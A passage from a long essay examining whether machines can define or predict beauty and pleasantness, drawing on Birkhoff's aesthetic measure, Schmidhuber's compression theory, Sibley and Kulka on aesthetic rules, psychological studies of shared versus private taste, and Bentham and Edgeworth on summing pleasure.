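No polygon can score higher than the square under these rules. Order cannot exceed 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7, so a polygon on five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. The equilateral triangle, the best of the triangles, scores 3.5/3, or about 1.17, and every other figure on four lines scores less than the square. Birkhoff drew this conclusion himself, but he warned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

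The scoring rules are hard to justify. The idea of order per unit of effort doesn't explain why vertical symmetry earns a point but horizontal symmetry doesn't. Tipping the square onto a corner lowers HV to 1 and M to 1.25 without changing its shape. Douchová notes that Birkhoff had to choose his definitions carefully for each class of objects so that M would reflect their aesthetic quality. So he needed some idea of which objects were beautiful before he could write the formula.

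Birkhoff also left out what he called connotative associations, which include everything an object means to someone beyond its form. If a pattern reminds Ines of her grandmother's house, that doesn't raise its score.

Science News' *From the January 9, 1937, issue* (1937) reported that the formula's values matched the emotional judgement of people who looked at the shapes. But according to Douchová, psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s asked volunteers which polygons and other objects they preferred, and usually found that the answers did not support the theory. *Echoes of the Land* (2025), a paper about an art installation based on earthquakes, describes the later experiments as contradictory.

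In a 1968 review, Harold McWhinnie pointed out that such studies had measured preference instead of aesthetic judgement. Since Birkhoff meant to exclude personal associations, people's preferences may not be a fair test of his formula. That would defend Birkhoff against the studies, but it wouldn't help someone using the formula to choose Ines's wallpaper, because that choice depends on her preferences.

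Later researchers have kept the ratio and made it more flexible. *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023) uses this version for music:

M = (ω₁H + ω₂S + θ₁) / (ω₃E + ω₄K + θ₂)

Here H is harmony, S is symmetry, and E and K are two measures of complexity. Birkhoff's theory does not give values for the four weights ω or the two constants θ. If a programmer sets them by fitting people's ratings, part of the definition comes from examples.

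### Beauty as a short description

Birkhoff deliberately left the observer out of his formula, whereas the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes beauty depend on what the observer already knows. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) starts from the idea that people continually compress what they see and hear, using its regularities to store it in fewer bits. Suppose a strip of wallpaper shows forty copies of a motif that takes 1,000 bits to describe. Storing each copy separately would take 40,000 bits. Someone who notices the repetition needs about 1,000 bits for the motif and a few more for the spacing, and fewer still if they already know the motif.

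Schmidhuber proposes that, among things an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest description in bits, given the observer's knowledge and method of encoding. (One sentence in his paper makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, which would reverse this, but his examples all favour fewer bits.) He applies the idea to faces. A person who has seen many faces can store a typical face once and then record only how each new face differs from it. A face close to the typical one therefore needs few bits and should look beautiful. Schmidhuber thinks this also explains why many people prefer faces like their own, since they see their own in the mirror every day.

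He distinguishes beauty from interestingness, which he defines as the rate at which beauty is changing:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t

B is the beauty of the thing D to the observer O at time t, and I is its interestingness. A thing is interesting while the observer is still learning to compress its description. A permanently dark room and a screen of random noise are both dull, because the room's description is already as short as it can be and the noise can't be compressed. On this account, a wallpaper could fascinate Ines for a month and then bore her, yet still be beautiful to her.

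One difficulty for Schmidhuber's theory is that a blank white wall has a shorter description than any wallpaper. He can reply that Ines does not regard a blank wall as comparable with a pattern, but then a machine needs to know which things she would compare, and the theory does not specify this. He also sets aside pleasures that come from outside rewards, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song associated with a first kiss. Much of what makes a bedroom pleasant may come from such rewards.

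Schmidhuber's formula is also easier to write down than to apply, because it depends on how a particular person's brain encodes patterns. Nobody has access to how Ines's brain does this, so a programmer would first have to learn a model of her from information about her.

*Beauty and structural complexity* (2019) tested a related idea on a large number of people. The researchers generated two sets of random abstract images, chosen to reduce cultural influences, and asked people to sort them by preference. People liked images of intermediate complexity best. The researchers also blurred out the fine detail and measured how much the PNG file format could shrink each image. The amount of shrinkage was a good predictor of people's preferences.

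The peak in the middle counts against any theory on which simpler is always better. It fits Schmidhuber's account of interest better than his account of beauty, because he expects very simple and very random things to bore people. But PNG compresses an image the same way whoever is looking, so the study did not test his claim that beauty depends on what the observer knows. The results do suggest that a crude measure can partly predict people's average preference, at least for abstract images with no associations.

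### How much a description can settle

*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (Kulka, 2009) argues that Sibley was right only about terms of praise. Ordinary descriptions can justify aesthetic terms that describe a style or character. Someone who has never seen Notre-Dame can conclude that it is Gothic after hearing about its pointed arches, ribbed vault and flying buttresses. Ordinary descriptions can also justify negative verdicts, such as calling a play boring because it repeats its first three minutes for two hours. A wallpaper program could therefore use written rules to find patterns in a given style and reject some bad ones, but on Kulka's view it could not use them to identify the beautiful ones.

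Kulka defends this remaining part of Sibley's thesis by arguing that there are no cookbooks for masterpieces. If someone could state conditions that guarantee beauty, artists could follow them like a recipe, and the manual would sell very well. He adds that a partial description picks out at most a style, and that every style allows bad works as well as good ones. The lack of such cookbooks is good evidence that nobody has found a usable recipe, but it does not rule out a function for beauty that is too long for anyone to print or follow.

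Kulka also discusses the objections of the philosopher Eddy Zemach, who pointed out that a musical score describes a piece in non-aesthetic terms and yet gives a good idea of what it is like. One could even describe a painting as a long list of numbers, with two for the position of each point and one for its colour. Kulka agrees that such a list determines the painting's aesthetic qualities, because someone could use it to make a perfect copy. This contradicts Sibley's remark that a description could be as full as one pleased without settling anything. But Kulka denies that the list is a rule, because it applies only to one picture and its copies.

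Zemach replied that an almost complete description should then make people almost certain. Kulka's counterexample is the *Mona Lisa*. Someone could make her cross-eyed and twist her mouth while leaving more than 99% of the numbers unchanged, and the mystery of her expression would be gone. This is a good objection to judging a picture by the share of numbers it has in common with a masterpiece, but a much weaker one to functions in general, because a function can give great weight to small changes in the right place. Similarly, adding "not" to a contract changes very few of its letters but can reverse the meaning of a clause.

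Sibley accepted that paleness and slimness typically count towards delicacy, and that the man without taste could conclude that an object was "very possibly delicate". He does not seem to have meant, as Kulka thinks he did, that ordinary features cannot even make it more probable that an aesthetic term applies. A machine that predicts Ines's reactions needs only probabilities, so it could use even such weak evidence.

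### The argument from supervenience

Zemach also thought that Sibley contradicted himself by saying that beauty depends on ordinary features while denying that any set of them is sufficient for it. Philosophers now often discuss this kind of dependence in terms of supervenience. Zangwill explains that if beauty supervenes on ordinary features, two things cannot differ in beauty without differing in some ordinary feature, and a thing cannot become more or less beautiful without changing in some other way.

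It follows that a function from features to beauty exists, even if nobody can state it. Let d(x) be the complete ordinary description of a thing x, and let b(x) be how beautiful it is. Supervenience means that if d(x) = d(y), then b(x) = b(y). Each complete description therefore goes with exactly one degree of beauty, so there is a function f such that b(x) = f(d(x)).

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak because the function might be just a very long list. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A list with a score for each form would satisfy the argument, but nobody could write it. Zangwill accepts supervenience but denies that there are interesting laws of taste, meaning generalisations that would let people predict beauty from ordinary features.

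Philosophers also disagree about what the description must include. Kendall Walton held that it must include a work's context, such as its origin or its relation to other works, but Zangwill disputes this. If Walton is right, a photograph of a wallpaper may leave out something that affects the wallpaper's beauty. If the machine's target is what Ines finds beautiful, the description must also include everything about her that affects her response at the time, such as her mood and the patterns she has seen before.

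### Whether beautiful things share a pattern

A machine can learn a function that picks out beautiful things only if those things share some pattern. If the function were only a list, knowing some of the entries would not help with the rest. The philosopher John McDowell argued in the early 1980s that the things an evaluative word applies to may share no pattern that an outsider could see. Even with descriptions, in ordinary terms, of everything a community has called by such a word, an outsider who does not understand what the community cares about may find nothing in them that she can use to apply the word to something new. Philosophers call a concept like this shapeless. McDowell was mainly concerned with ethics, but Sibley had made a similar claim about aesthetic terms. He thought that people learn these terms from examples but cannot derive from the examples any principles, "however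 complex", for applying them to new cases.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell that people learn an evaluative word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new things, often in agreement with one another. If the examples had nothing in common except that the word applies to them, a learner would have no reason to include one new thing and exclude another. They concluded that there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to put into words.

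McDowell's defenders can say that the examples are alike in deserving the same response, and that learners agree because they respond alike. Sibley's account of how children learn aesthetic terms fits this well. Adults teach the word "lovely" with roses and sunsets, which already attract a child's attention, and they call music jolly when the child is already inclined to skip or clap to it. Without these natural reactions, a learner would see nothing in common among the flowers, skies and tunes, and Sibley thought that the training would fail.

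But the child's reactions are regular too. The colours and sounds that reach her cause them, and she reacts to a new rose much as she did to the last one. The ordinary features of things therefore produce her responses in a regular pattern, through her nervous system. Someone who studies only the roses and the tunes may not see this pattern. A machine might need far more examples than a child to learn it, because it starts without the child's reactions, and it might also need information about the people who are responding.

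The argument from learning applies only as far as people agree about new cases, and they agree less about what is beautiful than about what is red. Even where a pattern exists, it may be practically impossible to find by observation alone, as Turing warned with his example of a program that returned one number when given another.

A machine that found the pattern might still not understand the concept. Jonker (2009), in *Aesthetic Realism and Metaphor*, defends Roger Scruton's view that calling music sad must have something to do with ordinary sadness, or else an invented word such as "keefy" would do just as well. Jonker imagines a learner who correctly groups all the keefy pictures but sees no connection between keefiness and sadness. People would doubt that she understood the word.

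### Written rules and learned functions

Sibley's argument works best against rules in which each feature always counts for or against a verdict. Suppose a programmer scores wallpaper with the sum w₁p + w₂f, where w₁ and w₂ are weights, p is 1 for pale colours and −1 for bright ones, and f is 1 for fine lines and −1 for thick ones. Ines likes pale colours with fine lines and bright colours with thick lines, and dislikes the other two combinations. No weights fit her taste, because the scores of the two patterns she likes, w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂, add up to zero and so cannot both be positive. For the same reason, the scores of the two she dislikes cannot both be negative.

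Multiplying the features solves the problem, because the product p × f is 1 for both patterns she likes and −1 for both she dislikes. Under this rule, the same pale colour can improve one pattern and spoil another, as Sibley said colours do, and the rule is still a simple function of ordinary features.

Nobody could write out all the combinations that matter among thousands of features. A programmer can instead use people's ratings to train a neural network, a program with very many adjustable weights. The trained network does not define beauty, and reading its weights would not teach anyone what beauty is. But it needs no list of sufficient conditions, and its output can be useful without being certain.

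Sibley's argument therefore gives good support to the part of premise 3 about writing, at least for words of praise, but much less to the part about learning. The man without taste was already learning from examples, and Sibley accepted that the man would often be right. A neural network can learn from far more examples, and only experiments can show how often it is right.

Sibley's point about slight changes still matters for such a network. If its training examples contain few near misses, it may not learn to detect the one clumsy line that ruins a pattern. It is also limited by the input its makers give it. Ines might love one of the two hundred patterns, or be unable to bear it, because it is the wallpaper from her grandmother's hallway, and the network could not learn that from pictures alone.

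## How well machines predict what a person will like

How well a machine can predict someone's taste depends partly on how much people agree with each other and how consistent each person is. If people agreed about wallpaper, a model trained on strangers' ratings would work for Ines too. If they disagreed but were each consistent, the model would need Ines's own ratings. If she gave a pattern 6 out of 7 one week and 2 the next for no reason, no model could predict her ratings. Psychologists have measured both agreement and consistency, and their results show a limit on how well any machine can predict taste.

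### Learning from ratings

Suppose a thousand people rate each of the two hundred patterns from 1 to 7. A developer converts each pattern into numbers and builds a model that turns those numbers into a predicted rating. The model starts with arbitrary weights, so its predictions are poor at first. A program measures the errors, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, and repeats this many times. The developer then tests the model on patterns left out of the training, because a model could do well on familiar patterns just by storing their ratings.

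This produces a general predictor, which gives each pattern a single score s(x) for everyone. A personalised predictor adds a correction for the person:

u(x, j) = s(x) + d(x, j)

Here d(x, j) is how much more or less person j likes pattern x than people in general do. The developer can estimate it for Ines by fitting extra weights to her ratings, or by finding people who rated other patterns as she did and using their ratings of x. The developer can also give a language model some of Ines's past judgements and ask it to answer as she would.

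An accuracy figure means little without two comparisons. The first is with the simplest baseline, which predicts the average rating for everyone. A personalised model that can't beat it has learned nothing useful about Ines. The second is with how consistently Ines repeats her own ratings, since nobody can predict the part of her ratings that changes at random.

### The limit on a general predictor

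Ines's rating of a pattern has three parts. Shared taste is how much people in general like the pattern. Private taste is how far her liking reliably differs from theirs. The rest is noise, which would be different next time, and comes from things like lapses of attention. Her stable liking, or true liking, is the sum of shared and private taste.

Let S be the shared part and P the private part, and suppose that they are uncorrelated. Their variances, which measure how widely the values spread from pattern to pattern, then add up. The correlation between a perfect model of shared taste and Ines's true liking is

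corr(S, S + P) = √(Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(P)))

If the two variances are equal, this is √0.5, or about 0.71. Her ratings also contain noise. If 80% of their variation is stable, shared taste accounts for half of that, or 40% of the total, and its correlation with her ratings is √0.4, or about 0.63. The same assumptions give limits for other ways of predicting her ratings.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with Ines's true liking | Correlation with her ratings |
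|---|---|---|
| One stranger's ratings | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| A perfect general model | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Ines's own ratings from another week | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| A perfect personalised model | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A perfect general model predicts Ines's ratings much better than a stranger's ratings do, but not as well as her own earlier ratings do. A perfect personalised model would predict them better than her earlier ratings, because those contain noise. So a model that predicts a person's ratings as well as her own earlier ratings do could still improve.

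Predictions with a correlation of 0.71 are useful but often wrong. If likings follow a bell curve, the perfect general model would be right 75% of the time about which of two randomly chosen patterns Ines truly prefers, compared with 50% for guessing. More computing power or more ratings from strangers would not raise that figure, because the remaining errors come from real differences between Ines and other people.

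### How much people agree about faces

The assumption that shared and private taste are about equal comes from research on faces. Many psychologists had concluded that people largely agree about who is attractive. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that they had misread Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well one group's average ratings would match those of another group the same size. Averaging cancels out private taste and noise, so alpha can be high even when individuals hardly agree. Eighty judges whose ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10 would produce an alpha of 0.90. For the same reason, a model that predicts average ratings almost perfectly may predict any one person's ratings poorly.

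Hönekopp had people rate the same faces twice, a week apart, to separate private taste from noise. If Anne rates Mary's face well above the average both times, the difference counts as Anne's private taste, but if she does so only once, it counts as noise. In one experiment, 31 people rated 77 white faces. In another, 31 Asian, Black and white judges rated 60 faces from the same three groups. In the largest, 100 students rated 54 white faces.

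Private taste made up 49%, 56% and 44% of the stable variation in the three experiments. Each judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.74 on average, while the ratings of two different judges correlated at 0.31 to 0.43. Given Hönekopp's variance estimates, a perfect model of shared taste would correlate with one judge's ratings at about 0.63, 0.57 and 0.65, close to the limit in the worked example.

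These figures leave out the tendency of some judges to rate every face lower than others do. If those judges really like the faces less, rather than just using the scale differently, the private share rises to 57%, 65% and 57%. The experiment with a hundred students suggests that the difference is partly real, because judges who gave lower ratings also tended to spend less time looking at the faces. A general tendency to like wallpaper less could affect whether Ines should put any up, but not which one she should choose.

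The private share also depends heavily on which faces people compare. When Hönekopp looked only at faces with middling average ratings, it averaged 84% across the experiments. With only the highest- and lowest-rated faces, it fell to 35%. Private taste varied by about the same amount in both sets, but the middling faces differed much less in shared appeal. The same would happen with a wallpaper catalogue whose buyers had already removed the patterns most people dislike. A general predictor would be good at removing those patterns but much less useful for choosing among the rest. If the private share were 84%, even a perfect general predictor would correlate with Ines's true liking at only √0.16, or 0.40.

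In *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes* (2015), Germine, Russell and colleagues studied where private taste comes from. They first tested over 35,000 visitors to a website and, according to Medical News Today, estimated that a person agrees with others about half the time. They then compared how 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of non-identical twins rated 200 faces. Identical twins have the same genes, while non-identical twins share about half of theirs, so if genes determined private taste, identical twins should agree much more closely.

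The twins' answers suggested that differences in private taste in faces come mainly from experiences that differ even between siblings. The New Statesman puts their share at 78%. This makes private taste harder to infer from someone's background. If taste in wallpaper works the same way, a machine given the taste of Ines's sister could still predict little about how Ines's taste differs from most people's.

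A later twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, also found that genes had only small effects on which images people prefer, including abstract images and scenes, but a substantial effect on how typical a person's taste is. General predictors work best for people with typical taste, so how well they work for a person may depend partly on genes.

### Landscapes, buildings and art

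A general predictor may work unusually well for faces. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, measured preferences for five kinds of image. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports agreement in that study of 66% for an ethnically diverse set of faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. These percentages measure agreement between people, not shares of stable variation, so they can't go directly into the formula above, and the order of the categories matters more here than the exact figures.

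People agree less about buildings than about landscapes, and this seems to reflect private taste rather than careless answers. In another experiment by Vessel and colleagues, the same people judged both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. The participants again agreed more about landscapes, but their answers were equally reliable for both kinds of image.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes affect nearly everyone's behaviour in similar ways, whereas people's responses to buildings and art depend on their own varied experiences. Wallpaper, like buildings and art, is made by people, so taste in it is probably more private than taste in faces. If so, even a perfect general predictor would do worse for Ines than the limit of 0.71.

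*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* attributes 19% of the variation in beauty ratings for a large and varied set of images to shared taste, 59% to private taste and 22% to changes when people rated the same image again. Even a perfect general model, which predicts the same rating for everyone, would therefore correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.19, or 0.44. A perfect personalised model, which also captures that person's private taste, would reach √0.78, or 0.88. Most of the variation a machine could learn to predict in these ratings is specific to each person.

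### Smells across cultures

Smells are a good test of how far people across cultures agree on what is pleasant, since people have long attributed differences in taste to upbringing. Fermented herring is a delicacy in Sweden, but others have called its smell the most repulsive in the world. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people from nine non-Western cultures to rank ten single-molecule odours from most to least pleasant. The participants included hunter-gatherers in Malaysian and Thai rainforests, farmers in Ecuador and office workers in Mexico City.

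The molecule accounted for 41% of the variation in the rankings, and culture for only 6%. The remaining 54% came from differences between individuals, which include personal taste and noise. To confirm that their method could detect an effect of culture, Arshamian and colleagues shuffled the odour labels differently for each culture, and culture then accounted for 41%. When they instead reassigned people to cultures at random, culture accounted for 2%, not far below the actual 6%.

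Given these shares, a perfect general model would correlate with one person's ranking at about √0.41, or 0.64. Adding the person's culture would raise this only to √0.47, or 0.69. The limit would probably be lower for smells that people actually choose between, such as popular perfumes. Arshamian and colleagues picked the ten odours to range from unpleasant to pleasant, and a wide range makes shared taste look stronger, as it did with Hönekopp's faces.

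Arshamian and colleagues also tested the best model from the DREAM Olfaction challenge (results published in 2017), a competition to predict how a molecule smells from its chemical features. The model uses several thousand of these features and combines many decision trees, each of which sorts molecules by a series of yes-or-no tests. They trained it on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules and then had it rank the ten test odours.

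In every culture, the model's ranking of the ten molecules was closer to the group's average ranking than a randomly chosen member's was. This is impressive, because the model had no data from those cultures or about those molecules. However, it does not show that the model predicted individuals' rankings well. A good general predictor should beat a stranger, as in the table above, because a stranger's ranking includes private taste and noise.

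The result still counts against a strong form of premise 3. Pleasantness depends on people's responses, and nobody has a written definition of it, yet a machine trained on one city's ratings predicted the average responses of hunter-gatherers on another continent. But single molecules are simpler than most of what people smell. The smell of a kitchen, for example, is a mixture, and whether someone finds it pleasant may depend on whose kitchen it is.

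### Predicting liking for paintings

In 2021, Iigaya and colleagues tried to predict how much people like paintings, using both visual features they chose themselves and a neural network. According to Zhang and Kreiman's *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, people in a laboratory and online rated how much they liked artworks on a four-point scale. Iigaya's team first predicted these ratings from 13 chosen features, such as hue, contrast and whether the picture contained people.

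They then used a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in about a million images. Its early layers respond to simple visual features and its later layers to more complex ones. Iigaya and colleagues retrained only its last layers, using ratings for some of the artworks. The network could predict liking, and its later layers predicted it better than its earlier ones. It also contained information about the 13 features, although nobody had programmed them in.

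This supports the distinction in the previous section between writing a function and learning one. But Zhang and Kreiman claim only that the network captured some universal aspects of aesthetic judgement, and people in Vessel's experiment agreed less about art than about any other category. Zhang and Kreiman also imagine an AI system that leads each visitor to the Louvre on a tour suited to their own taste, which would depend mainly on learning the part of that taste that other people don't share.

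Networks that analyse images have improved since 2021, so the accuracy of that one is weak evidence of what current models can do. A better network could recognise that a pattern shows ferns in the style of a particular designer, and learn subtler combinations of features. But if it is still trained to predict the average rating, it has the same limit as any other general predictor.

### Whose taste the average matches

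A limit that holds on average can hide large differences between people. *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) tested how well the published scores for a standard set of photographs predicted the choices of new people. Developers use such scores as the right answers when they train and test models of image quality. Each of the 165 participants saw a hundred pairs of photographs and was asked which photograph in each pair they enjoyed more. They could also answer that they enjoyed both or neither, or that the images were too different to compare.

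The published scores correctly predicted between 29% and 58% of a person's answers, depending on the participant. Each answer had three possible outcomes (one image, the other, or no preference). For 12 people the scores did worse than random guessing, even though Goree and colleagues chose the cut-off for "no preference" that gave the highest average accuracy.

They also combined the new participants' answers into a score for each photograph, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the published ones. A leading model had a reported rank correlation of 0.879 on the usual test, which compares a model's scores with published ones. A model can therefore match published scores closely even when those scores are a poor guide to what other people enjoy.

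Some of this gap may come from the wording of the questions. The original raters judged the "aesthetic" of each photo, while the new participants said which photo they enjoyed more, and someone may admire a photo without enjoying it. It is also unclear how much of the difference between participants reflects taste. No participant saw the same pair twice, so someone whose answers the scores predicted badly may have had unusual taste or may have answered inconsistently. Repeating some pairs, as Hönekopp repeated his faces, would help distinguish the two.

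Goree and colleagues also tested a personalised model, which adjusts its predictions after seeing a few of a person's choices. It too worked significantly better for some people than for others, and neither demographics nor the style and content of the images generally explained who would be badly served. They therefore advise against judging personalised models by standard datasets. A model that does well on average for the people in a dataset may still do badly for Ines.

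In *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?*, Goree concludes that an average of many people's views is not neutral, since it will always be closer to some people's taste than to others'. For example, when he photographed a Kandinsky print while moving his phone, the phone automatically selected a less blurry frame, although he might have wanted the blur. Developers build the same kind of preference into an image generator when they use a general predictor as its reward model.

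Goree and colleagues present their result as evidence against Kant, because they see averaging as a way to reach what Kant called disinterested judgement. Kant would probably have rejected this view of averaging, since he did not think that widespread liking proved beauty. The result is clearer evidence against the practical assumption that individual departures from an average score are just noise.

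An average also doesn't show how much people disagree about an image. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, found two sets of four images with the same average beauty, but people disagreed much more about one set than the other. They then asked 52 new participants to estimate the average and the variation of their own ratings for each set. Participants estimated their averages well but could not estimate the variation.

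A general predictor could therefore help Ines more by predicting the spread of ratings as well as the average. Two wallpapers may both average 5 out of 7, one because nearly everyone quite likes it and the other because people either love it or hate it. Even without information about Ines, the machine can predict her reaction to the first with some confidence, but for the second, asking her would be better.

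### What private taste depends on

Private taste is stable, but this doesn't guarantee a machine can learn it. Ines might dislike ochre in every pattern, and a model could learn that from a few ratings. Or she might love one pattern because she remembers it from the wallpaper in her grandmother's hallway. That reaction is equally stable, but a model couldn't predict it from her other ratings.

Research on colour suggests that associations of this kind follow some rules. Chamberlain describes a theory by the psychologists Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss that people like a colour more if they like the things they associate with it. People associate blue with clear skies and clean water, for example, and dark yellow with biological waste. Palmer and Schloss recorded which objects people associated with each colour, how much people liked those objects and how closely the objects matched the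 colour. A score based on these answers predicted colour preferences very well.

The associations vary between cultures. In a later study, symbolic meanings, such as red for revolution, better predicted Chinese participants' preferences, while objects such as apples better predicted Americans'. The method did not work for the Himba people of Namibia. It could still help a machine predict one person's taste. If Ines described what ochre reminds her of, the machine's predictions might improve more than they would with another dozen ratings.

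Chamberlain also reviews less encouraging findings. People differ widely in which rectangle proportions they prefer, though each person's preferences are stable, and some people find private meanings even in very simple patterns. How much someone likes symmetry in one kind of object does not predict how much they like it in another. So Ines's ratings of vases may be a poor guide to her taste in wallpaper, and a machine should collect ratings of the kind of thing it will recommend.

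Age, gender and home region are a poor substitute for such ratings, at least for smell. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* measured how 909 people in 16 regions perceived smells, including their pleasantness and strength. On one of its two overall measures, age explained 1.1% of the variation, gender 0.3% and region 9.6%.

This matters when developers instruct a language model to imitate a particular person. If the instructions contain only Ines's age, sex and home town, the model may write a convincing speech about wallpaper in the voice of a woman who fits that description, but it has little information about how Ines's taste differs from her neighbours'. A record of patterns, novels or chairs she has liked and disliked is much better evidence because it reflects her private taste.

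Convincing prose is also a poor test of the imitation, so it is better to keep back some of Ines's ratings and see how well the model predicts them. It should do better than the average rating and better than the same language model with no information about her. If it doesn't beat that uninformed model, its success comes from general knowledge of what people like. Asking Ines to rate the hidden items twice would show how much of the remaining error comes from her own inconsistency.

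### How many ratings a machine needs

A simplified calculation gives a sense of how much data personalisation takes. Use the proportions from the worked example, in which 40% of the variation in Ines's ratings is shared taste, 40% is private taste and 20% is noise. Suppose that the machine already predicts the shared part perfectly, and that her private taste is a simple sum of her reactions to k separate features, such as ochre, stripes or large flowers, which all matter equally. She then rates n patterns that vary these features in a balanced way, with at least as many patterns as features. The fraction of the variance in her private taste that the machine can predict is

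n / (n + k/2)

The term is k/2 because the noise has half the variance of private taste. With ten features and 20 ratings, the fraction is 20/25, or 80%. The correlation between the machine's predictions and Ines's true liking then rises from 0.71 to about 0.95. If her private taste depends on a hundred features, she needs to rate 200 patterns, the whole catalogue, to get the same result.

Real taste is more complicated than this because features interact. In the earlier example, Ines liked pale colours only with fine lines, and a machine has to learn each such interaction too. But a machine with data from many people may find that certain preferences tend to occur together. If most people who dislike ochre also dislike large flowers, one answer from Ines gives information about both. The machine can also choose what to ask, and it learns more by showing her a pattern people disagree about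 than one nearly everyone likes.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a claim about prediction. A machine with no information about Ines can do better than chance, especially at ruling out patterns that most people dislike. With a few dozen of her ratings, it may predict what she will like well if her taste depends on a few features. It will do worse if her taste is unusual and depends on many combinations of features.

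## Whether pleasantness can be measured as a quantity

The calculations in the previous section treat ratings as amounts. Anyone who averages a 6 and a 2 to get 4 assumes that the steps between the numbers are equal. This assumption seems more reasonable for pleasantness than for beauty, because people readily say that a headache has eased a little or that one chair is much more comfortable than another. If pleasantness comes in amounts, a programmer could write an objective function for it in one line, as the total pleasantness of a person's experience, and premise 3 would be hard to defend.

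### Bentham's list and Edgeworth's instrument

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described how to calculate such a total in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For one person, he wrote, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it will come. Someone judging an act should also consider how likely the pleasure is to lead to more pleasures (its fecundity) and to be free of later pains (its purity). The seventh dimension is extent, the number of people affected. Bentham adds up each person's pleasures, subtracts their pains, and then adds the results for everyone.

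Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought people already reasoned in a similar way about property. Land is worth more to a buyer who will get it sooner, keep it longer or be surer of getting it. He admitted that the buyer never thinks about the intensity of the pleasures, because that depends on what each owner does with the land. This is a serious gap, because nothing measures intensity as simply as a clock measures duration or a census counts people.

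Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), tried to fill the gap. Edgeworth, an economist, imagined a perfect instrument called a hedonimeter, which continuously registers how much pleasure someone feels and draws it as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and a line marking zero:

H = ∫ p(t) dt

Here p(t) is the height of the curve at time t, and H is the total. Edgeworth's unit of height was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He took this idea from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes it as part of his attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science.

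### What the sum assumes

Suppose Ines wears a hedonimeter for one evening with each of three wallpapers, and it records only the hours she spends in the bedroom.

| Wallpaper | Readings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 8 for one hour, then 1 for three hours | 11 |
| Calm | 3 for four hours | 12 |
| Plain | 2 for seven hours | 14 |

These totals require a single scale that covers both the thrill of the bold pattern and the restfulness of the calm one, and that has equal steps. If the two steps from 6 to 8 are twice as large as the others, the 8 should be a 10, and the bold pattern's total rises to 13, higher than the calm pattern's.

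The ranking also depends on where zero is set. If Ines feels neutral at a reading of 1, every reading is one too high. The calm pattern then scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the plain one 1 × 7 = 7, which reverses their order. This happens because the two evenings differ in length. If the hedonimeter recorded four hours with every wallpaper, moving the zero would change all the totals equally and leave their order unchanged.

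Finally, the sum assumes that pleasantness adds up across moments, so that an hour rated 8 followed by three hours rated 1 is worth as much as the same hours in reverse order. The philosopher Simon Knutsson does not believe that quantities of pleasure or pain have enough structure for anyone to sum them.

A machine can sometimes do without these assumptions. If Ines finds the calm pattern more pleasant than another at every moment of the same evening, the machine can choose between them without measuring how much more pleasant it is. It does need amounts when it has to compare one intensely pleasant hour with several mildly pleasant ones.

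Edgeworth argued that just noticeable increases in pleasure are equal units. If someone preferred one such increase to another, the preferred increase would have to contain more pleasure. It would then contain at least two noticeable steps, so it could not be a single step. He admitted that this was not a proof and called the equality a first principle. The argument assumes that any difference in size between two steps would be noticeable, which a critic would deny.

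There is evidence that such steps are unequal for ordinary sensations. *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk, 2000) describes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's argument that, if they were equal, a stimulus ten steps above the weakest detectable one would seem twice as intense as a stimulus five steps above it, but it does not. Stevens instead asked people to give one stimulus twice the number of another if it seemed twice as intense. His conclusion depends on trusting people to use numbers in this way, and pleasure may differ from brightness or saltiness. Even so, his conclusion leaves Edgeworth's unit with little support.

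Pleasure and pain may also not lie on opposite sides of a single zero. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, say it is open to doubt whether the two are the straightforward opposites they seem to be. A song can be sad and enjoyable at once. If a pattern gives Ines 3 units of pleasure and 3 of discomfort at the same time, the sum is zero, the same as for a blank wall, though she might not find the pattern and the wall at all alike.

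### Different kinds of pleasure

John Stuart Mill accepted that pleasure was what made life good but denied that only its amount mattered. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Ines, for example, might not give up reading poetry for any amount of time looking at wallpaper. But if reading a poem is worth 100 units and an hour of looking at wallpaper is worth 1, then 101 hours of wallpaper are worth more than the poem, which Mill would reject.

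One reply is to keep a single number but give up simple addition. If n hours of wallpaper are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, their value is 0.5 after one hour, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. It never reaches 1, so a poem worth 1 would be worth more than any amount of wallpaper.

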